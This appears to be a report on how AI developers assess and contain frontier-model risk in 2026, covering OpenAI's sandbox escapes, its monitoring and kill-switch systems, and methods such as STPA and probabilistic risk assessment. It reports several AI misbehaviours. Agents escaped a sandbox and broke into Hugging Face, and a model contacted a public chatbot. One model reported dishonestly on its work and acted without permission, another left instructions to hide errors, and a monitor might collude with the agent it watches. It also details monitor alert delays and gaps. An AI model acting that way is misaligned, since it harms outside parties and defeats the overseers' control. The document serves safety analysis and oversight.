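Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside review of Risk Reports. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not done so for the August report. METR has since questioned the report's methodology while agreeing that the risk is low.

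The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an article hostile to METR, reports that METR began an eight-week inquiry in September into four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into outside systems. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. This addresses some of the limits on METR's review of the pilot. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic has also approached other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, and plans three levels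 of access.

A separate METR study, published on 5 November, shows that redactions can still limit what outsiders learn. Using internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details could help others speed up too, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. If METR's estimate is right, the models now improve as much on such tasks in the six months between two Risk Reports as they used to in a year.

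## OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

Anthropic's risk reports mainly assess models that its staff or customers already use, but OpenAI had a serious incident while it was still testing its models. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools) escaped the closed environment where they were taking a cybersecurity test. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and gained access to a limited amount of private data. OpenAI described this as the most severe incident of its kind so far, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. A safety case written for a model's release would have come too late to prevent it, so OpenAI began to require one before training.

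### One barrier with little behind it

The test relied heavily on sandboxing, which means running a model in an environment that restricts what it can reach. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the agents were working under reduced safeguards. Testers often reduce safeguards for cyber tests because they can't measure a model's ability to attack if it refuses to try.

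OpenAI also had automated monitors, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated them on internal use and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It did not monitor every test or training run in which a model could use tools, so some had little protection if the sandbox failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company "should not rely on sandboxing alone".

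In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The company also held back its largest planned run while it improved three safeguards: alignment training, which makes a model less likely to attempt something unauthorised, security measures, which limit what it can reach, and monitoring, which detects attempts so that staff can respond.

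In the new monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, tool use and full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. After the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the job. A model could therefore keep acting for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, even if everyone follows the rules. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it covers.

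OpenAI had also started to introduce network controls meant to stop a single compromised component from giving a model internet access. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The controls may not have been complete by then, but the escape showed that OpenAI could not yet assume containment would hold. OpenAI said it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

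### What OpenAI wants to see before a run

In late September, during this pause, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover the use of a model inside or outside the company. Under them, the people who want to run the training first submit structured safety documentation.

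| Subject | What OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Remove tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and set limits on how far models may recognise tests |
| Containment | Have models attack the sandbox and every service they could touch, to find gaps |
| Monitoring | Watch runs live for misaligned actions, and store transcripts so that nobody can alter them |
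| Dissent | Have someone outside the team that wrote the documentation report on what could go wrong |
| Approval | Give each senior reviewer a veto |
| Response | Pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time |
| Disclosure | Investigate incidents and publish the findings |

OpenAI also recommends hiding the model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model, to avoid the kind of training pressure METR had asked Anthropic about.

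OpenAI does not claim that this documentation amounts to a full safety case. "We treat safety cases as an aspirational north star we are building towards," it wrote. It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard when each more capable model behaves in new ways. Training also changes the model, so a test at the start of a run may no longer apply by the end. OpenAI therefore relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment.

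The dissent report gives somebody the job of challenging the argument, which nobody did in practice for the Nimrod's safety case. The vetoes should also help. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes approval by a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If each independently had an even chance of spotting a serious flaw, a majority vote would stop half of the flawed runs, while individual vetoes would stop seven out of eight. But the three reviewers read the same documents, so they could all miss a hazard that the documents leave out.

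In their performance reviews, senior managers are also to be held accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident. This gives them a reason to prevent incidents, but could also give them a reason to classify an incident as minor.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the full set of guidelines a good aspirational list. He would add vetoes for the board and technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He also wants an attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. A failed escape attempt is evidence about the model's alignment as well as about the sandbox. He doubts that even all these measures together would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

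Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected incident. The company aims to publish a disclosure within six business days if the case is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer, particularly when they involve other organisations, so an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would have no fixed deadline.

### A safety case as a permit

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's access to models. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. Output ends within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room itself fails, it denies all requests.

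This makes it much harder to continue a run after someone has decided to stop it. It is also odd given that OpenAI admitted in September that safety cases were an aspiration, and six weeks later was requiring one for every such job. Either the company had made very fast progress, or it uses the term for documents that fall short of its own ideal. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI appears not to have published a complete safety case.

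If there are many research jobs, staff who need an approved safety case before starting each one may come to treat it as a form to fill in. It would be useful to know how many safety cases the reviewers have rejected and how often a dissent report has changed a run.

### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. During the escape on 20 September, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

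These times would have left staff long enough to prevent the July break-in, but they are weak evidence about the next escape. Even if both cases were fair, independent trials, two detections out of two would show with 95% confidence only that the monitor catches more than 22% of such escapes. The replay was not a fair trial, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what the agents had done. In the September case, OpenAI might not have learned of the escape if the monitor had missed it, so known escapes will tend to be those the monitor caught.

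METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, directly tested the 21 July version of OpenAI's monitoring system and found several weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

False alarms could also be a problem. Suppose one research job in 10,000 includes a serious escape attempt, and the monitor catches every attempt but also flags one harmless job in 500. Staff would get about 20 false alarms for each real attempt. The sepsis alerts had the same problem. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often Control Room stops jobs or how many stops followed false alarms.

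### A cancelled release and a review at each stage

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said this model was not one of those whose training it had paused.

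The decision shows that alignment tests can stop a release at OpenAI, whereas testers' doubts about GPT-4o did not stop one in 2025. But OpenAI gave up comparatively little by withholding this model, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month and the company hopes to train further models from the same base. Withholding a model that it badly needed would be stronger evidence of its standards.

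By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Who or what uses the model | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in sandboxes without live internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | Alignment, controls on the system and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment and controls on the system |

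Moving a model to internal deployment can make it considerably more dangerous. Employees may give it access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so a fault that was harmless in a sandbox could now leak data. The review has to consider the model together with its new access, much as the warehouse truck needed a new assessment when its owner doubled its speed. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but this wording doesn't specify which decisions must go to either body.

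### Four outside assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models and safeguards. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company links the work to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September under which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

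| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, on agreed claims and models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
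| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce will also see safety-case documentation. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer follow-up in 2027 that would cover how test results affect release decisions.

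Apollo's part comes closest to testing a safety argument. It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action against the developers' intentions:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

As in Anthropic's pilot, the claims depend on one another, and the second and third are much weaker if the fourth is false. The first claim also has a possible defeater, at least for one model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors from users.

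Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. This is better than the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions on their own authority. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

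### Access that falls short of the pledge

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Under Apollo's terms, assessors contacted by an employee who is not on the approved list must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

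That restriction makes it harder to find problems that nobody at the top knows about. Suppose 5 of 1,000 employees know of an overlooked hazard. If the assessors interview 20 people chosen at random, they have only about a 10% chance of meeting one of the five. They would be more likely to learn of the hazard if the five could come to them in confidence.

Time also limited the outside investigation of the July incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers had a total of six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, the critic of safety cases, was one of the three, and he said that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

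OpenAI replies that no standards exist for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that they can get statements about things they learn informally. These are reasonable terms for a pilot, and the assessors may still find important faults. But none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as Mowshowitz points out, so their reports won't show outsiders whether a reviewer's veto or a dissent report works in practice.

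### Who decides what is safe enough

OpenAI writes the requirements, approves the safety cases and decides when to resume training. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, says in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that work waits until a run meets the requirements, however long that takes. The pauses support her claim, but they don't show whether the requirements are strict enough, and the people who bear the risk may want a different standard. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that OpenAI assumes the training must happen and tries to minimise incidents, whereas the public expects a guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses at all.

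David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major launches, resigned in the autumn. In an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he agreed with others who had left that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and argued that their culture has to change as well as the rules. California's attorney general makes a similar accusation in a lawsuit against OpenAI, citing 80 incidents. OpenAI told Axios that the incidents it had disclosed resulted from insufficient security controls and models that advanced faster than it had expected.

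OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports. Outsiders can't judge who is right. The dispute matters for safety cases because an employee has to write the dissent report, and employees who think they could be dismissed for criticism may soften it.

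Both sides agree that models could become harder to monitor. The researchers' open letter warned that models' written reasoning could become unreadable to human supervisors, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. OpenAI's research leaders replied that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry. If models keep getting harder to monitor, as GPT-6 Astra did, monitoring will provide less support for each new safety case.

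### Shared thresholds

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed common standards for all developers. Before a model passed an agreed level of capability, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI argues that common rules would keep a careful company from falling behind its competitors. It describes its own pause as costly, and did not know whether other companies were applying comparable standards.

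The levels would be based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

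A developer can measure perplexity on any text without designing a task, but the result depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that figures from different companies are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Extra computing, which helped models in the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, would also leave the underlying model's perplexity unchanged. A model could therefore become more dangerous without reaching the next threshold. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests, and the choice of those tests may matter more than perplexity. It has published perplexity figures for its own models, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code.

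The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what governments would do. In another post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI argues that international standards could define high-quality evidence and set a minimum level of rigour for safeguards. With such standards, a reviewer could reject a safety case for a stated reason instead of relying on the developer's judgement of what is enough.

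Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It could give the three companies one set of requirements and make their safety cases easier to compare. But the developers will still be setting their own requirements unless people outside the companies also have a say in them.

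## Which safety-engineering methods carry over to general-purpose models

If AI developers agree on common standards, someone will have to decide which methods those standards require. Engineers in older industries have used several safety methods for decades, and researchers have recently tried some of them on general-purpose models. How well a method carries over depends mainly on whether its assumptions about the system hold for these models.

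### Hazard analysis through control loops

In traditional hazard analysis, engineers mostly ask which part might break. They could have missed the danger in the Nimrod that way, since it is at least as likely as not that every part worked as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, treats an accident as a loss of control instead. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and ask how each command could become unsafe.

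In one example of a control loop, a coding agent can change an AI company's software. The safety team controls the agent through a "stop" command and learns what it is doing from a monitor's alerts. Analysts using STPA consider four ways the command could lead to harm. The causes given here are invented.

| Problem with the "stop" command | What happens | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The team never gives it | The agent sends confidential code out of the company | The monitor doesn't cover this kind of job |
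| The team gives it when it shouldn't | The agent leaves a repair half finished and a service goes down | A false alarm |
| The team gives it too late | The agent's harmful change is already in use | The alert waited in a queue |
| The team lifts it too soon | The agent repeats the same action | Managers wanted the project finished |

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on commands that arrive too late to prevent damage. Even if the monitor raises the right alert and the team makes the right decision, the command is useless if the agent can do the damage first. OpenAI's targets allow 30 minutes for an alert and another 30 for staff to assess it. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that hour.

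*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses a language-model agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets. In one scenario, the agent is shut down too late because security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers who are under competitive pressure. In another, a command to wipe the agent's memory fails and nothing checks whether it worked. In a third, the agent persuades the person who audits its work to approve something suspicious.

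An existing safety case sketch for the same scenario did not state these causes explicitly. But it was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for using a systematic method than for using STPA in particular.

Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods. In the first, they read AI companies' public safety frameworks as a design document and looked for missing pieces. They recorded about 50 items, many about missing roles. For example, the public documents assign nobody to report incidents or pause a deployment. They name someone who can widen a deployment but nobody who can narrow it.

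The other method identifies ways a system can become unsafe even when every part works normally. Carlucci and colleagues noticed that the same policies govern the developers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitor. If managers gradually relax those policies to save work, all four safeguards weaken together. This risk would not appear on a threat list that starts from what a model might do, because the problem is in the organisation.

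These findings come from a generic company reconstructed from public documents, so real companies may have the missing roles internally. Carlucci and colleagues also used a language model to suggest many of the scenarios, and they describe the results as candidates for a developer to check. Two incidents disclosed the following month fit the findings about late feedback and late commands. OpenAI's agents were outside their sandbox for more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about three months to discover a breach from April. The incidents are modest support for the method because late feedback is a fairly obvious hazard, though both companies had missed it in practice.

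STPA can also reveal faults in the software around a model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied it to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. The study found that the tool might never log some requests to the model and might attribute documents to the wrong model version, faults that testing the model alone would not reveal.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) assumes that analysts can work out who controls what. This is realistic for an agent inside a company, but less so for an open chat service, where the outcome depends on what millions of people do with the answers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists prompts to help analysts find causes specific to AI. It covers only a simple control structure, and leaves models that modify their own training and groups of agents for later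 work.

STPA also gives no probabilities, and two teams of analysts may draw different diagrams of the same company. However, it needs neither a failure history nor a complete specification, which makes it the easiest of these methods to apply to a general-purpose model. It can also require little staff time. Mylius cites a pilot on the reliability of Google's online services, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found several defects. Had Google known about these defects earlier, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

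### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely accidents are, which STPA does not. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes its first large-scale use, a US study of nuclear reactors published in 1975. The study used fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its causes, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial event through each safeguard that might stop it.

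Here is an event tree with invented numbers, for an agent that tries to leave its sandbox 100 times a year.

| Does the sandbox hold? | Does the monitor raise an alert? | Do staff stop the agent in time? | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (95%) | | | 95 |
| No (5%) | Yes (90%) | Yes (80%) | 3.6 |
| No (5%) | Yes (90%) | No (20%) | 0.9 |
| No (5%) | No (10%) | | 0.5 |

The last two rows add up to 1.4 uncontrolled escapes a year. The company can also use the tree to decide what to improve. Halving the sandbox's failure rate would reduce the total to 0.7, whereas raising the staff's success rate from 80% to 90% would reduce it only to 0.95.

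To draw an event tree, analysts have to know every branch in advance and estimate its probability given the events before it. Jackson and colleagues think this works for reactors and aircraft, whose failures engineers can specify, but not for general-purpose models in open-ended settings. Unlike a failed pump, OpenAI's long-running model kept trying ways around its restrictions, and an event tree drawn beforehand would probably have had no branch for that.

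Carlucci and colleagues chose not to quantify loss of control. They give three reasons: there is no accepted way to divide it into steps, no such catastrophe has happened, and tests of how models tend to behave are still too immature to provide inputs.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues try to make the method work with coarser numbers. Assessors review a model's capabilities, its knowledge, the actions available to it and the parts of society it could affect. For each path to harm, they choose a likelihood band and a severity band, each roughly a factor of ten wide, and write down their assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

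Giving a probability as a band is more honest than giving an exact figure that nobody can justify, but the uncertainty grows with each step. If an event tree multiplies three probabilities, each known only to within a tenfold band, the result could fall anywhere in a thousandfold range.

Cyberattacks are easier to quantify because they have a history. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different attacks. Each calculates

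expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker completed the one before. Murray and colleagues estimated each factor for attackers without AI, then asked experts how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular test exercises. This method links test scores to harm, which an inability argument does not do.

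Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, one of nine attack models, alone required about 50 estimates from each expert. Because collecting estimates this way was slow, the researchers used a language model, prompted to play five different experts, for the other eight.

On the attack that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high when estimated by the human experts. In two of the other attack models, the simulated experts' estimates implied that the AI of 2025 made attackers less dangerous, partly because the estimates had narrower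 ranges than the original data. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Estimates of biological risk vary less than one might expect. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if more people became able to make a dangerous virus, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. A summary of the same work, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives 0.1% and 0.6%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters about any human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical capabilities.

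The risk therefore rises by a factor of five to seven in all three. But the last two figures are medians, which don't show how much individual experts disagree, and the bioterrorism report describes all its forecasts as highly uncertain. New evidence can narrow the range. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk moved notably closer together after participants saw the results of a laboratory trial. However, participants also saw one another's forecasts, so some may have just moved their own towards the group's.

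*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. The 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes the uncertainty of that average, not the spread of the experts' answers. If 100 experts had rated this risk, an interval of that width would imply a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, more than the average itself. The survey also defined a catastrophe very broadly, so that either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count.

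Regulators have not settled how precise such estimates must be. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define what that means. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the Code also accepts purely qualitative estimates, so a developer may be able to report a risk simply as "low".

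For now, event trees are most useful for comparing safeguards and finding which unknown number matters most. Their totals are too uncertain to show that a model meets a limit such as one catastrophe in ten million years.

### Formal verification and the ACAS Xu networks

A mathematical proof could avoid this uncertainty. The standard example for learned components is ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its engineers replaced a table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It recommends a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

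In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) listed ten properties that such networks should have and tried to prove them. One is that the network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone at high speed.

The Reluplex solver searches for an input that violates the property. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range. Each network has 300 internal units. A unit is active if its input is positive, in which case it passes that input on, and otherwise it outputs zero. Once the solver fixes which units are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. There are 2^300 combinations of active and inactive units, or about 10^90, so the solver rules out huge groups of them at once.

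Katz and colleagues proved the head-on property for all 42 networks they checked it on, but their solver found that one of these networks violated a different property. When vertical separation was large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should have repeated that advice or reported "clear of conflict", but for some inputs it recommended something else. Random testing might never have found those inputs. A proof covers the whole range of inputs instead of a sample, so it needs no 3/n limit.

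The proof covers only the network, so it can't show that the aircraft's sensors measured the distance correctly or that the ten properties are the ones that matter. Rounding errors in the solver's arithmetic could also cause mistakes.

The method worked because the networks were small, with about 13,000 parameters each, and because engineers could state the property as limits on five physical quantities. A language model has billions of parameters. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, it can receive 10^100 different prompts of 20 tokens. Better solvers might eventually handle some of this scale, but engineers would still have no specification to check. Nobody can express "gives no dangerous medical advice" as limits on tokens, because the same sentence may be safe for one reader and dangerous for another.

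Engineers can still prove properties of the software around the model. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. When a user books a private medical appointment at the same time as a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why.

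Doshi and colleagues used STPA to derive requirements for the agent, then turned them into precise rules for how it uses its tools. One rule bars emails from containing information that is private from the recipient, and another requires an email to all attendees whenever an event changes. Separate software checks each tool call before it runs and can block it or ask the user to confirm it, so an email containing private information is stopped even if the agent tries to send it.

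They then described the agent, tools and rules in a formal language and had a program check every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks when the rules were left out but none when they were included, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings and notify people.

Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model and had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a running agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, so an appointment marked "public" by mistake could still leak. They limited the work to agents with one task because the requirements for a general-purpose agent would be too broad to state precisely. Proof therefore suits permission checks, sandboxes and narrow tools, but it can't yet support a general claim that a language model is safe.

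### Independent layers and common-cause failure

Engineers often use several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose each of two monitors misses 1 harmful action in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

But if the second monitor misses 30% of the actions that the first one missed, the result is

0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 3 in 1,000

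The pair then misses 30 times as much as the first calculation suggests, even though each monitor's own score is the same. If every further layer also missed 30% of what got past the earlier layers, the company would need five layers instead of two to reach a miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

Similar models are likely to miss some of the same problems. If a company builds its agent and its monitor from the same base model, both were trained on the same text, and a harmful action that one fails to recognise may also get past the other. An attacker can then look for a single trick that works on both. The scenario that Mylius analysed includes a monitor that is another copy of the suspected agent, and the two might cooperate to hide something.

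This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards. Safeguards of different kinds can also fail this way. Carlucci and colleagues describe a human reviewer who reads the agent's explanation together with its code, and may then check whether the code fits the explanation rather than whether it is safe. They also point out that when a company upgrades its agent overnight, a monitor and permissions tuned to the old agent can become inadequate at the same time.

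Neither Mylius nor Carlucci and colleagues measured how much the failures of any two safeguards overlap. Measuring this requires testing the second safeguard on cases that got past the first. By the 3/n limit, testers would need 300 such cases with no misses to show that the second safeguard misses fewer than 1% of them. If the first safeguard misses 1 attack in 100, collecting those cases would take about 30,000 attacks. Butler and Finelli found the same obstacle with multiple versions of flight software.

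Developers can reduce the overlap by choosing safeguards that work in different ways. A block on network traffic doesn't interpret the agent's text, so a persuasive explanation can't get past it. A reviewer could examine the agent's actions before reading its explanation. Layering safeguards is worthwhile, but a safety case should multiply their failure rates only if somebody has measured the overlap. Otherwise, the cautious assumption is that two safeguards together fail as often as the better one would alone.

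### Incident reporting and change control

Aviation improved partly by learning from accidents and near misses. In the United States, aircraft operators must immediately notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. NASA runs a confidential system for pilots and other staff to report their own mistakes. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

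Two recent sets of rules require incident reports about general-purpose models. Companies voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mandatory for developers of frontier models.

| | US aviation | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers or operators report | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches | Injuries from stolen models or loss of control, catastrophic harm, some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
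| First deadline | Immediately | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who receives the report | An independent accident investigator | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | The state's emergency services office |
| Exposure | Published flight hours and departures | Not part of the report | Not part of the report |

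SB 53 covers few near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only under the provision on deception. That provision excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, and the break-in began during a test. The EU Code is broader here because a serious cybersecurity breach can count without any injury. Neither set of rules provides an equivalent of the NTSB, which can investigate an accident without relying on the company's own account.

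Public data can't yet provide an incident rate. California will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Databases of AI incidents rely largely on what journalists notice. Even with a complete count of detected incidents, calculating a rate would also require a measure of exposure, such as the number of tasks agents carried out, and an estimate of how many incidents went undetected.

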